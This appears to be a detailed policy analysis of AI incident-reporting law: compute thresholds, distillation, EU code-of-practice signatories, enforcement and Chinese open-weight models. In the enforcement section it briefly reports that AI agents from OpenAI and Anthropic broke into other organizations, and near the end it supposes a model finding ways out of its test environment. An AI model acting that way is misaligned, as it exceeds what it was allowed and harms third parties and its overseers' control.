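An earlier draft of the California bill was probably broader, because the Assembly's September 2025 analysis lists "excluding foundation models that do not meet the compute threshold" among the changes made to address opponents' concerns. This exclusion leaves out the smaller models of companies that already have a reporting system and the staff to run it, so the extra cost of covering them would have been fairly low.

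A lower compute threshold would not have closed every reporting gap. According to KQED, there is no report on the Hugging Face hack partly because the law excludes safety evaluations.

### Better training methods

A compute threshold tracks capability only while the same number of operations produces roughly the same capability. Developers keep getting more from each operation through better data, model designs and training recipes. Nesov roughly estimates that if Fable 5.0 took 3 × 10^26 operations, and methods that became available in 2026 cut the compute needed to a third, a new model of equal capability would need about 10^26. California's threshold is 10^26, and its rules cover only models above it.

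If the gain were threefold every year, a model that initially needed 3 × 10^26 operations would need 10^26 after one year, 3.3 × 10^25 after two and 1.1 × 10^25 after three. In the fourth year the requirement would fall below the EU's threshold as well. Real progress is less regular but moves in the same direction.

Rising compute budgets have the opposite effect, so the number of models trained with more than 10^26 operations can grow even as each operation yields more capability. The models that fall below the threshold are those just behind the leaders, which may be as capable as the covered models of a year or two earlier.

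Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen, so it provides some evidence of how fast models are improving. OpenAI published this figure for 13 models going back to GPT-3.5. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) found that the loss has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 through 2025. Bigger training runs and better methods both lower the loss, so the trend alone does not show how much of the change came from efficiency.

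Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, has proposed that each company promise not to go past a given loss until it can understand and monitor its models well enough. Kaplan welcomes the data but sees drawbacks in basing limits on loss. Loss describes only the first stage of training, so it misses whatever reinforcement learning adds afterwards. It would also be hard to write into a reporting law, because the figure depends on the test text. OpenAI measured its models on text from its own codebase, which no other company has.

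Companies can also test capabilities directly. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI's Astra model had reached a safety threshold at which, according to the company, it might be able to carry out sophisticated cyberattacks on its own. A law could use a similar threshold, but a developer would not know whether it was covered until it had trained and tested the model.

### Distillation

Distillation trains a smaller model, the student, on the outputs of a larger one, the teacher. For example, the student might learn to reproduce the teacher's answers to several million questions. This avoids much of the trial and error in the teacher's training, so the student can reach a similar level on many tasks with far less compute.

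If a company trains a teacher with 3 × 10^26 operations and a student with 4 × 10^25, SB 53 covers the teacher but probably not the student. The law counts compute used for changes to "a preceding foundation model", and a student usually starts with its own weights. The EU would add the compute used to generate the teacher's answers to the student's total, but Recital 111 does not mention the compute used to train the teacher, so the student's total would still be far smaller than the teacher's.

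New York's legislature tried to close this gap in 2025 by passing a version of the RAISE Act that also covered models distilled from a frontier model, if the distillation cost more than $5 million in compute. The March 2026 amendments dropped this rule when they brought the act into line with California's law.

The rule would have been easiest to apply to a company's own student models, because the company knows exactly what it used to train them. It would have been much harder to apply to a rival that copied answers from a public service, since the rival might not admit it. Even so, the rule would have covered the small, cheap versions that companies make from their own largest models.

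Nesov speculates that Anthropic may have done something like this with Opus 4.8, by continuing its pretraining with help from the larger Mythos model. This possibility illustrates how a model below the compute threshold could get part of its ability from a model above it.

### The EU's power to go below its own line

The European Commission can classify a model as a systemic-risk model even if its training took fewer than 10^25 operations. It can act on its own initiative or after an alert from the scientific panel, a group of independent experts that advises the AI Office. Annex XIII of the Act lists what it must consider:

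- the number of parameters;
- the quality or size of the training data;
- the compute used for training;
- the types of input and output, such as text, images or biological sequences;
- results on capability tests;
- the model's reach in the EU market, which the Act presumes to be high once 10,000 registered business users there have access to it;
- the number of registered end users.

A student model that scores nearly as well as its teacher and has 50,000 business customers could meet several of these criteria. Its provider would then have the full set of duties, including reporting incidents. The provider may ask for a reassessment after six months.

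It is unclear whether the Commission has ever designated a model trained with less than 10^25 FLOP. The criteria require evidence that the AI Office may not have, because providers of smaller models supply technical documentation only on request. A model would probably have to attract attention before anyone examined it, and designation would not produce reports of incidents that had already happened.

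The Commission can also change the 10^25 figure through a delegated act, a type of secondary legislation that doesn't require reopening the whole law. In California, only the Legislature can change the state's threshold.

### How many models are above each line?

*Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts that between 103 and 306 models will exceed 10^25 operations by the end of 2028, and between 45 and 148 will exceed 10^26. The research group Epoch AI had identified just over 30 models above 10^25 by June 2025. Reaching the low end of the 10^25 forecast would take about 20 new models a year from then, and reaching the high end would take nearly 80.

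A reliable count for the end of 2026 is hard to make because developers rarely publish how much compute they used for training. Researchers estimate it from clues such as a model's price, its speed and the size of the company's data centers. Kaplan wrote that public estimates for Claude models had typically been too high. An error as large as Nesov's would matter most for models that researchers place just above a threshold. If the true figure is a third of the estimate, every model they place between 10^25 and 3 × 10^25 FLOP is below the EU threshold.

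The Anthropic disclosure therefore makes the forecast for 2028 look only somewhat high, because the disclosure concerns one developer and other companies may rely more on large training runs.

### A federal line at 10^25

Anthropic has reportedly proposed that the United States adopt the EU's compute threshold. On October 17, 2026, the investor David Sacks, formerly President Trump's adviser on AI, wrote on X that a safety bill written by Anthropic was circulating in Congress. *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (24/7 Wall St., 2026) reports that the draft would classify models trained with more than 10^25 operations as frontier systems. Sacks accepted that some of its ideas might be reasonable for "true frontier companies", but he argued that it would eventually cover most of Silicon Valley and harm start-ups.

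The cost of training supports part of his argument. At 10^15 operations a second per chip, 10^25 operations take about 2.8 million chip-hours. At a rental price of $2 an hour, that costs about $5.6 million, compared with $56 million for 10^26. Many start-ups can raise $5.6 million, and better chips will lower the price. A compute threshold that seemed high in 2023 may soon apply to companies with a few dozen employees.

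But a higher threshold can also leave out models from leading companies. Seven weeks after Sacks's post, Kaplan revealed in an article that a 10^26 threshold left out most of the Claude models of 2026. Sacks wanted the rules to apply only to companies at the true frontier, and Anthropic is clearly one of them. A federal law could satisfy both concerns by combining a 10^25 threshold for models with a test of company size, such as California's revenue threshold. Large companies would then report on their mid-sized models, while a start-up with one such model would have few duties or none.

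Maldonado describes the same trade-off in general terms, warning that a broad definition burdens fairly harmless models while a narrow one misses dangerous ones. The choice looks easier for incident reports than for full risk frameworks, because a company with no incidents would have nothing to file.

### California's yearly review

By January 1, 2027, and every year after that, the California Department of Technology must recommend to the Legislature whether to update three of SB 53's definitions. According to AGORA's copy of the law, "frontier model" should apply to models at the frontier of AI development, "frontier developer" to developers who are themselves at the frontier, and "large frontier developer" to frontier developers with ample resources.

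Judging by Kaplan's article, the definition of a frontier model no longer meets its goal, because some models that advanced the frontier in 2026 used fewer than 10^26 operations. The article appeared four weeks before the department's deadline, which leaves little time to consider it in the first review.

The department must consider how early, how easily and how verifiably a person can tell whether a definition applies. A compute threshold can be applied early, because a developer can plan a training run and know its approximate total compute before starting. It is also fairly easy to apply, apart from questions such as how to count two versions of one base model. But it is hard to verify. SB 53 asks for definitions that people other than the developer can check, and outsiders were wrong about Claude's training compute until Anthropic corrected them. The Legislature could make compute easier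 to verify by requiring developers to state it in the transparency report, although that would cover only models already above the threshold unless the Legislature extended the report to smaller ones.

Unlike a compute threshold, a capability test would let independent testers check a released model themselves, but nobody could be sure of the result before training. A rule for distilled models would be hard to verify from outside, as compute is, because only the developer knows for certain what it trained on.

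The department must also consider similar thresholds in federal law and international standards, and adopt a federal definition where it is consistent with SB 53's purposes. If Congress enacted a 10^25 threshold, the department would have a strong reason to recommend the same one. It must consult academics, companies and the open-source community, some of whom will probably object that a lower threshold would cover models that researchers and small firms build.

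Ziosi and co-authors list which companies to cover among the early choices that will shape California's approach for years. The department's advice will matter most if it separates the two uses of the 10^26 threshold, which now determines both who is a frontier developer and which of that developer's models are covered. The Legislature could keep 10^26 for identifying developers and use a lower figure, perhaps the EU's 10^25, for their models. No start-up would gain new duties, and California would receive incident reports on far more of the models that large companies sell.

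## Companies that have not signed the EU code of practice

The AI Act gives a provider the same duties whether or not it has signed the code of practice. Signing is one way to show compliance, and a non-signatory has to show it some other way. Meta, the best-known company to refuse to sign, must still report serious incidents involving any systemic-risk model it offers in Europe. But because Meta refused, the AI Office may not receive some information unless it asks, and other information may arrive late or in a form that officials can't easily compare with other companies' reports.

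### Who has signed

The European Commission announced the first signatories, about 26 companies, on August 1, 2025 (Kroet, 2025). It listed 28 on its website on April 17, 2026, and 21 on September 9, 2026.

The best-known names on the September list are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon, IBM and Mistral AI. The other 14 are Aleph Alpha, AI Studio Delta, Almawave, Black Forest Labs, Bria AI, Cohere, Domyn, Dweve, Fastweb, LINAGORA, Open Hippo, Pleias, ServiceNow and WRITER.

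xAI has signed only the Safety and Security chapter, according to a note under both lists. Eight names disappeared from the list between April and September, including Accexible, Humane Technology and Lawise, and AI Studio Delta joined. The Commission does not explain the changes on the page. Companies may withdraw at any time, but none of the leading developers did. The list has no Chinese developers.

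Most of these companies will probably never file a risk report under the code, because its Safety and Security chapter is for providers of systemic-risk models. The experts who led the drafting assumed that only about 5 to 15 providers would have the chapter's duties, according to their statement in the Future of Life Institute's online edition of the text, *Safety & Security Chapter*. If there are ten such providers, each one that refuses to sign removes a tenth of the group from the code's reporting system.

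### What signatories send the AI Office

The Safety and Security Framework is a company's overall plan for managing systemic risk. The chapter by Samwald and colleagues requires it to include:

- the company's risk tiers, which are levels of danger that call for stronger protections, and the protections it would need at each one;
- its criteria for deciding that a risk is acceptable;
- an estimate of when it expects to have a model above the highest tier it has reached so far;
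- the points during development at which it runs quick tests, set for example by time or training compute;
- whether outsiders, including governments, influence its decisions to develop or release a model;
- who in the company is responsible for which part of risk management.

The estimate gives the AI Office notice of models that don't exist yet. It can be a range of dates or a set of probabilities, but the company must justify it and state its assumptions.

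The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) divides responsibility for risk among four roles: oversight, ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance. It also includes a detailed checklist for companies.

A signatory must finalize its framework at least two weeks before putting the model on the market. It must then review the framework at least once a year, and sooner if it has reason to think the framework is no longer adequate. One such reason is a serious incident or near miss involving a similar model, even another company's.

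The Model Report covers one model and describes the result of a full risk assessment. The company identifies the systemic risks, analyzes each one and decides whether the risks are acceptable. If they are not, it adds protections and repeats the assessment.

Incident reports are due within 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm. According to a summary by the Future of Life Institute (2025), they must include a timeline, the harm and who suffered it, the chain of events, the model's role in them, the company's corrective actions and a root cause analysis. Signatories accept that they must keep records in advance, because the evidence may be scattered or overwritten by the time they learn of an incident. Under the code, a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, which should make companies less reluctant to file one.

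Companies that have signed the code may still not produce a full set of documents. The code allows small and medium-sized companies to be exempted from some reporting commitments. The AI Office also said in 2025 that it would treat signatories as acting in good faith even if they had not yet put every commitment into practice.

### What a non-signatory must show

A non-signatory must tell the AI Office what measures it has taken and explain how they meet the Act's requirements. In its FAQ, the European Commission suggests that the company do this through a gap analysis, comparing its measures with those in the code. For example, if the code asks for an estimate of when the next risk tier will be reached, a company might write that it makes no such estimate and instead tests every model before release. The FAQ gives no deadline or standard form for this analysis.

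| Information | From a signatory | From a non-signatory | Effect of not signing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice that a model meets the 10^25 threshold | The Act requires it | The Act requires it | None |
| Plan for managing risk | Unredacted framework within five business days of approval | An account of its measures in its own format | Harder to compare |
| Estimate of when models will reach a higher risk tier | In the framework | Only if the AI Office asks | Probably lost |
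| Risk assessment of each model | Model Report before release | No fixed date or format | Delayed until the AI Office asks |
| Report of a death or another harm listed in the Act | Within 2 to 15 days | "Without undue delay" | Possibly delayed |
| Report of stolen weights that have not yet caused harm | Within five days | Arguably not required | Possibly lost |
| Root cause of an incident | Within 60 days of resolving it | No fixed date | Delayed and harder to compare |

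A signatory that reasonably suspects its model contributed to a death has ten days to report it. A non-signatory might spend three weeks confirming the model's involvement before reporting and still argue that it acted without undue delay. The AI Office could disagree and use the code's ten-day limit as a benchmark, but the company would not have committed to meeting it.

Suppose hackers steal the weights of two systemic-risk models on the same day, one from a signatory and one from a non-signatory, and nobody has yet used either copy to hurt anyone. The signatory must report the theft within five days. The non-signatory may conclude that it has nothing to report, because the theft has caused no death, damage to infrastructure or breach of fundamental-rights law, unless it counts the theft itself as serious harm to property. The AI Office would then know about only one of the thefts and would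 have no reason to suspect that the same group was behind both.

### Meta's refusal

Meta announced in July 2025, about a week after the Commission published the code, that it would not sign any of it. Joel Kaplan, the company's chief global affairs officer, argued that the code created legal uncertainty for developers and that some of its measures "go far beyond the scope of the AI Act" (Kroet, *Meta rebuffs EU's AI Code of Practice*). He also shared the worry of several European companies that the rules would slow the release of frontier models in Europe and hold back businesses that wanted to build on them.

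Kaplan's second reason is partly right. Article 55 does not mention estimates of future risk tiers, yearly framework reviews or reports of thefts that have harmed nobody. Those are also the items the AI Office is most likely to lose when a company refuses to sign. The code's drafters would reply that Article 55 tells companies to assess and reduce systemic risks without explaining how, so any workable guide has to be more detailed than the law.

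His first reason is weaker. A signatory has a published list of measures to follow, while a non-signatory has to persuade the AI Office that its own plan is good enough. Signing still leaves some uncertainty, because the code states that following it is not conclusive evidence of compliance.

According to the Commission's FAQ, companies that have not signed, such as Meta, may receive more requests for information and for access to test their models, because the AI Office will know less about how they comply. Bertuzzi (2025), in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released*, reported that signatories could also expect smaller fines. The US administration accused the Commission of forcing American companies to sign.

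In July 2025, Meta's main models were the open-weight Llama family, but it did not publish the weights of Muse Spark, released in April 2026. By September it had released version 1.3 but had not decided whether to publish that version's weights, according to *Meta's new AI model edges closer to OpenAI and Anthropic* (Constantin, 2026). Meta claimed that Muse Wonder, released in October, matched ChatGPT and Claude on coding and professional work, but it published no benchmarks to support this, according to *Meta says its new Muse model has reached the AI frontier* (Constantin, 2026).

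If Muse Wonder is a systemic-risk model, the decision about its weights does less to determine Meta's obligations under the Act than that article suggests, because the exemption for open models does not apply to systemic-risk models. Meta's claim that Muse Wonder matches ChatGPT and Claude suggests that it is a systemic-risk model, since Meta would find it awkward to argue that it trails the most advanced models.

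Closed weights also make incidents easier for Meta to notice and report. More people in Europe may soon use its models, because the company announced in *Meet Muse* (2026) on December 7, 2026 that its Muse personal agent was available in the EU. An agent that books trips and finds products can cause different kinds of accidents from a chatbot that only answers questions.

Meta published version 1.1 of its Frontier AI Framework in the same month that it refused to sign the code. The Future of Life Institute (2025) has compared that framework and other companies' published frameworks with the code's measures. If Meta has trained a model with more than 10^26 operations, SB 53 also requires it to publish a framework and follow it. The AI Office can read these public documents, but they may have redactions, while signatories must give the AI Office an unredacted version.

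### xAI's partial signature

Elon Musk's xAI signed the Safety and Security chapter but rejected the other two, which it accused of "overreach", according to TechInformed. It therefore made the same promises as OpenAI and Google about frameworks, Model Reports and incident deadlines, so anyone counting incidents can treat it as a full signatory.

xAI opted out of the code's Transparency and Copyright chapters. The Transparency chapter provides a standard Model Documentation Form, and the Copyright chapter suggests practical ways to meet the duty to have a copyright policy. A company that opts out of a chapter can't use it to show compliance but keeps the legal duties. xAI must still meet all the Act's requirements for every provider, including having a copyright policy and technical documentation that covers every item the Act lists, such as training compute. Officials may have to compare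 xAI's documents with other companies' standard forms.

This gap matters more to authors, musicians and publishers than to people who track accidents. But signing the Copyright chapter is a poor guide to how open a company is about its training data. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reported in August 2026 that many developers had published no summary of their training content or one with little detail.

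The September 2026 list still named xAI, which SpaceX owns, but a Grok model sold under the SpaceX name could have a different provider under the Act. It is unclear whether xAI's signature would carry over to that provider.

### Two other lists of signatures

Meta has signed a different EU code of practice, on labeling AI-generated content such as deepfakes. The Commission published it in 2026 to help companies meet transparency rules that began to apply on August 2. More than 180 organizations had signed it by the end of July, according to Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026). The European Commission names Meta among the prominent signatories, along with Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. The code is unrelated to systemic-risk reports, so a headline that Meta has signed an "EU AI transparency code" does not mean that Meta will send the AI Office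 a framework.

Meta also signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, voluntary commitments that companies made with President Trump on September 29, 2026. Reuters (2026) reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* that six companies had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due by January 31, 2027.

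| Company | General-purpose AI code | Labeling code | Among the six companies in the White House announcement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Google, OpenAI | All chapters | Signed | Yes |
| Microsoft, Mistral AI | All chapters | Signed | No |
| Meta | None | Signed | Yes |
| xAI | Safety and Security only | Not among the Commission's examples | Yes, through SpaceX |
| Nvidia | None | Not among the Commission's examples | Yes |

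Meta has signed two of the three, so it evidently doesn't object to voluntary commitments in general. The accord and the general-purpose AI code are both voluntary, but a company that refuses the code still has to obey the AI Act, while one that refuses the accord has made no promise. The accord may produce useful evidence about Meta, particularly if its outside auditors test how the company detects incidents. But the announced deadlines concern the companies' own safety teams, audits and controls, and none of them involves sending the results to the AI Office.

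### Enforcement since August 2, 2026

The AI Office can now demand documents, evaluate models and ask for access to them, and the Commission can restrict a model's sale. Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, notes that these powers apply wherever a company has its headquarters, and that refusing a request for information is itself grounds for a fine.

The maximum fine is 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with €200 billion in turnover, that is €6 billion. Below €500 million in turnover, the fixed amount is higher, so a company with €100 million in turnover could be fined 15 percent of it. SB 53 caps penalties at $1 million per violation.

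Fines can also come years after the violation. *EU draft lets AI Office restart 5-year fining clock* (Rijo, 2026) describes draft rules under which any of six investigative steps would restart the five-year time limit for imposing a fine, up to a total of ten years.

Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's technology chief, told Euractiv that the first formal requests, sent in August, covered how companies protect their models from theft, how much access they give outside evaluators, what they do with outsiders' safety recommendations and how they monitor models after release. She did not name the recipients. She said some providers had received no request because the Commission had been in close contact with them for months. Meta did not immediately answer when Euractiv asked whether the Commission had contacted it, and neither did Anthropic, Google, Mistral or OpenAI.

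Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model providers in the EU, thinks the requests are a sign that the AI Office expects every provider either to sign the code or to meet the requirements of its three chapters in another way. If he is right, a company that refuses to sign would still have to do almost all of the work.

The Commission also asked more than 30 companies how they comply with copyright rules. It chose companies that had not published a training-content summary or had ignored informal questions. The signatory list had 28 names in April and 21 in September, so even if every signatory received these questions, a few of the recipients almost certainly had not signed the Copyright chapter. This is the only sign so far that enforcement has reached non-signatories.

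No public action names a company that has not signed the EU code of practice. The two companies known to face questions about safety incidents, OpenAI and Anthropic, have signed the whole code. According to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which recounts Euronews's reporting, the AI Office wrote to them after deciding that the documents they had volunteered about their agents' break-ins at other organizations were insufficient. In November it asked for more. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) lists the questions, including how many incidents had happened, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed since.

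Formal proceedings against OpenAI and Anthropic could begin in December or be delayed until January. In *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, Stanciuc (2026) reports that a Commission spokesperson confirmed only that the Commission had sent requests and was assessing the replies. Since the AI Act exempts research, the Commission may have to argue that the companies failed to assess the risks of their internal testing.

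All this work falls to the unit that evaluates models, which had 36 staff in July 2026, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). The experts who led the drafting of the Safety and Security chapter had called for 100 people in the AI Office's safety unit and 200 for the Act as a whole. They also complained that nobody at the office was assigned to follow frontier AI developments.

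### Does it matter whether a company signs?

Meta appears to have faced few consequences so far for refusing to sign. It has kept releasing models and brought its agent to Europe, and the Commission has taken no public action against it. The companies closest to a formal investigation are signatories. This doesn't show that signing makes an investigation more likely, because their agents' break-ins were public and would have drawn questions anyway, but it does suggest that signing offers limited protection.

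The reports from companies that signed the code are also less uniform than the code makes them look. Each company defines its own risk tiers, so one company's second tier may be another's third. In an open letter to EU leaders, summarized by Uuk, three civil society groups point out that the most demanding duties depend on what companies declare about themselves. The letter's signatories, who include the AI researcher Stuart Russell, want the EU to check claims about matters such as training compute and test results. The AI Office would need to be able to check these claims as much for companies that signed the code as for Meta.

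The argument that refusing to sign does harm is partly about staff time. If ten companies' frameworks follow one outline, an official can compare their sections on acceptable risk in an afternoon. If an eleventh company sends a gap analysis in its own format, someone has to work out which parts correspond and write back about anything missing. On a staff of 36, each such exchange takes time away from testing models.

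Still, the AI Office can get most missing documents by asking. If it wants Meta's estimate of when its models will reach a higher risk tier, it can send a formal request and fine the company for ignoring it. Missing incident reports are more serious, because an official has to suspect an incident before asking about it. OpenAI and Anthropic received their questions after they disclosed their incidents. A theft of model weights that a non-signatory decided not to report would not prompt such questions.

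The AI Office can now also learn of such an incident through a complaint tool, a whistleblower tool and a channel for companies that build on other providers' models. These will work better for incidents that outsiders can see, such as a faulty answer in a customer's product, than for those that only a few employees know about.

The AI Office could also ask every provider of a systemic-risk model the questions it asked OpenAI and Anthropic in November, perhaps twice a year. Meta would then have to state how many incidents it had recorded, using the AI Office's definition, and could be fined for a false answer. The AI Office would learn of an incident months later than it would from a signatory, but it could at least include Meta in the count.

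## Chinese developers of open-weight models

No Chinese company has signed the code of practice either, and Chinese companies make many of the strongest open-weight models. Alibaba makes Qwen, DeepSeek makes V4 Pro, Moonshot AI makes Kimi, and Z.ai (formerly Zhipu AI) makes GLM.

These companies can be missing from risk reporting for several reasons at once. A model may fall below California's compute threshold, and its developer may have little revenue. The developer is based in Beijing or Hangzhou, where California and EU officials have little power. Customers also run downloaded copies, which the developer cannot monitor.

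In late September and early October 2026, an attacker breached several of South Korea's largest banks within days. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) cites public reports that the attacker used a Chinese open-source hacking tool running on a DeepSeek model. If the attacker ran a downloaded copy of the model, DeepSeek had no way to notice the attack. The banks have no reason to report the attack to OES or the AI Office.

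### Compute and revenue

A model's published size is rarely enough to determine whether it exceeds a compute threshold. Moonshot describes Kimi K3.1 Pro as a model in the 3-trillion-parameter class, according to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026). A common rule of thumb estimates the compute used in the first stage of training by multiplying six by the number of parameters the model uses for each token (a word or piece of a word) and the number of tokens in the training text.

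Suppose the text has 30 trillion tokens. If the model used all 3 trillion parameters for each one, training would take 5.4 × 10^26 operations. Many large models save compute by using only a fraction of their parameters at a time. With 100 billion in use the total would be 1.8 × 10^25, and with 50 billion it would be 9 × 10^24. The same published size therefore fits every row of this table:

| Training compute | Duties under the EU AI Act | Duties under SB 53, if it reaches the developer |
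|---|---|---|
| 10^25 or less | Ordinary duties, fewer with an open licence | None |
| Above 10^25, up to 10^26 | Notification, risk assessment and serious-incident reports | None |
| Above 10^26 | Same as the row above | Incident and transparency reports; full duties if revenue is above $500 million |

Distillation from other companies' models could also let a developer train a model close to the frontier with fewer than 10^26 operations. The House committee wrote that federal investigations had found major Chinese developers using proxy networks and fraudulent accounts to collect the outputs of American models.

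Alibaba would probably be a large frontier developer if any Qwen model passed 10^26 training operations, because the revenue test would count sales from its shopping sites as well as from AI. Whether DeepSeek and Moonshot would qualify if they passed the same threshold depends on their own sales and on who controls them.

Z.ai's revenue is small for a developer of its importance. It earned $105 million in 2025, according to *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's AI testing body. Its market value was about $65 billion in July 2026. Even if Z.ai had trained a model using more than 10^26 operations, it would have only the lighter duties this year. Its revenue has doubled every year since 2022. At that pace it would reach $840 million in 2028, and the full duties would begin in January 2029, or earlier if a controlling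 owner's revenue triggered them.

### When a download is on the EU market

The AI Act applies to any provider that places a model on the EU market, wherever the provider is based. Placing a model on the market means supplying it in the EU for the first time, for distribution or use, in the course of a commercial activity, whether paid or free. Recital 97 lists direct downloads among the ways to do this, and the Commission's July 2025 guidelines give the example of uploading a model to a public repository.

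If Moonshot publishes weights that companies in the EU can download, it has probably placed the model on the EU market, even if it has no office or paying customers there. Moonshot could argue that a free release is not a commercial activity, but that argument is weaker because it also runs an AI assistant built on the same models.

A developer can avoid this by clearly excluding the EU from the model's distribution and use. Under the guidelines, a company that then builds the model into a product for the European market becomes the model's provider. A small software firm could take on the duties for a systemic-risk model that it did not train and cannot fully document.

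Article 54 of the Act requires a provider based outside the EU to appoint an authorized representative in the EU before placing a model on the market. The representative checks that the provider has prepared its technical documentation, keeps a copy for ten years, and answers the AI Office's requests. If the provider breaks its obligations, the representative must resign and tell the AI Office why. Officials therefore have a contact in the EU, but the representative can give them only the information the developer shares.

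Providers that release a model under a free and open-source licence don't need a representative unless it is a systemic-risk model. Some Chinese releases may not qualify for this exemption, because the Commission's guidelines do not treat a licence as open if it restricts use above a certain scale or requires a separate commercial licence for some uses. Moonshot released Kimi K3's weights under a custom licence, according to TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*. The House committee reports that new Chinese licences require some large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements.

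A Chinese company could appoint a representative without any public record of it, because the representative gives the AI Office a copy of its mandate only on request. Outsiders can more easily check whether a company has notified the Commission of a systemic-risk model, because the model should then appear on the Commission's public list.

Providers of models on the market before August 2, 2025 have until August 2, 2027 to comply, TechInformed reported. This later deadline covers DeepSeek's early releases but not V4 Pro, Kimi K3 or GLM-5.2, which all came out in 2026.

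If a Chinese provider ignored the Act, a fine would be hard to collect unless the company had assets in Europe. Restricting the model's sale could remove the files from download sites, but it would not affect copies people had already saved.

### Foreign developers under state law

AGORA's copy of SB 53 defines a frontier developer without any condition on where the developer is based. It defines "deploy" as making a model available to a third party, without mentioning California. Read literally, both definitions could cover a company in Hangzhou.

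Whether a court would apply them that way is less clear. California courts generally presume that state laws do not govern conduct outside the state unless the Legislature intended them to. A court also needs a sufficient link between the company and California. A developer that sells hosted access to Californian customers has a much clearer link than one that only posts files on a website.

New York's law covers location in more detail. It applies to frontier developers that make their models available in New York, according to Davis Wright Tremaine. A large frontier developer must also file its ownership statement before it develops, deploys or operates a frontier model there "in whole or in part". That wording would help the state apply this requirement to a company that serves New York customers from computers in Singapore, because part of the service takes place in New York.

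New York's rules help less when a model is downloaded. A Manhattan bank that runs a Chinese model on its own servers is operating the model, but companies that only use or host other developers' models are not frontier developers. The state could argue that the Chinese company made the model available in New York by publishing it on Hugging Face, which has its headquarters there. The penalty for not filing the statement is $1,000 a day, or $365,000 a year, and New York would have the same trouble as the EU in collecting it.

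### How widely American companies use the models

On November 20, 2026, two Republican committee chairs, John Moolenaar of Michigan and Andrew Garbarino of New York, published the results of a seven-month investigation into American companies' use of Chinese AI (House Select Committee on China, *China is Trying to Get U.S. Companies Addicted to Chinese AI Models*, 2026). Investigators obtained documents and briefings from Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, the developer of the coding tool Cursor. The companies used Chinese models for customer assistance, coding and taking inventory (Smalley, *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*, 2026).

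Airbnb runs customized Qwen models on servers in the United States. Each day they handle about 80,000 exchanges with guests and hosts and summarize roughly 250,000 support cases and calls, according to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026). DoorDash had deployed 25 Chinese model families that had each cost it at least $5,000 in computing and operating expenses. It estimated that replacing one model embedded in a larger system could take six months.

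Neither Airbnb nor DoorDash had paid a Chinese developer or signed a commercial agreement with one, so sales figures are a poor measure of how much people use these models. Alibaba also has no customer account that would let it see what happens on Airbnb's servers. Airbnb's 80,000 exchanges a day come to about 29 million a year. If one in a million led to serious harm, there would be about 29 cases a year, and Alibaba would learn of them only if Airbnb or a guest told it.

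All three companies have their headquarters in San Francisco, so the people most likely to notice a problem with a Chinese model may work in the same state as OES. SB 53 does not require them to report the problem unless they are frontier developers themselves, but they could still report it as members of the public.

The chairs wanted to warn against dependence on China, and three companies are not a representative sample of American business. But the committees had access to the companies' internal records, which outside surveys lack, and Airbnb's use alone is substantial.

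Price explains part of these models' appeal. In its evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro, CAISI (2026) found only one American model of similar ability and price, GPT-5.4 mini. DeepSeek's model was cheaper on five of the seven tests used to compare them. Across the seven, its cost ranged from 53 percent lower to 41 percent higher.

### The gap between open and closed models

The gap is usually measured as the number of months since the best closed models reached the level of today's best open-weight model. In the spring of 2026, CAISI estimated that DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind. By July, it judged that Z.ai's GLM-5.2 matched the overall ability of GPT-5.2, which was six months older, and the hacking ability of Claude Opus 4.6, which was four months older.

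Other estimates focus on hacking, where the danger is easiest to test. In July Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) put open-weight models four to seven months behind, down from six to ten months. In October Barry used an index built from several hacking tests in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, an analysis for the research group Epoch AI, and put GLM-5.3 level with the closed frontier of six or seven months earlier.

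| Estimate | Date | Model | Area | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI | May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Five areas combined | About 8 months |
| CAISI | July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | All areas tested | About 6 months |
| CAISI | July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Hacking | About 4 months |
| AISI | July 2026 | Open-weight models | Hacking | 4 to 7 months |
| Barry | October 2026 | GLM-5.3 | Hacking | 6 to 7 months |

The House committee argued that it is no longer safe to assume a six-month lead in hacking. It cited Anthropic's finding that GLM-5.3 could build complete exploits, meaning working attacks on software flaws, at a level comparable to Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic had withheld Mythos Preview from general release five months earlier because of this ability. Barry's estimate of the gap for GLM-5.3 is a month or two longer, so Barry and the committee disagree more about how alarming the gap is than about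 its length.

A gap of about six months limits how much warning officials get from incident reports. If OpenAI reports that a new model has started finding ways out of its test environment, officials may have only a few months before anyone can download a model with similar skills.

### Results of the government tests

CAISI's assessment of GLM-5.2 compared it with three American models. The table gives selected scores in percent, including some for DeepSeek V4 Pro:

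| Test | GLM-5.2 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Claude Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Building exploits for flaws in Chrome's code engine (ExploitBench) | 21 | | 38 | 41 | 57 |
| 285 hacking puzzles (CTF-Archive) | 39 | 32 | 48 | 71 | 66 |
| Rewriting programs in another language (PortBench) | 42 | 44 | 61 | 78 | 80 |
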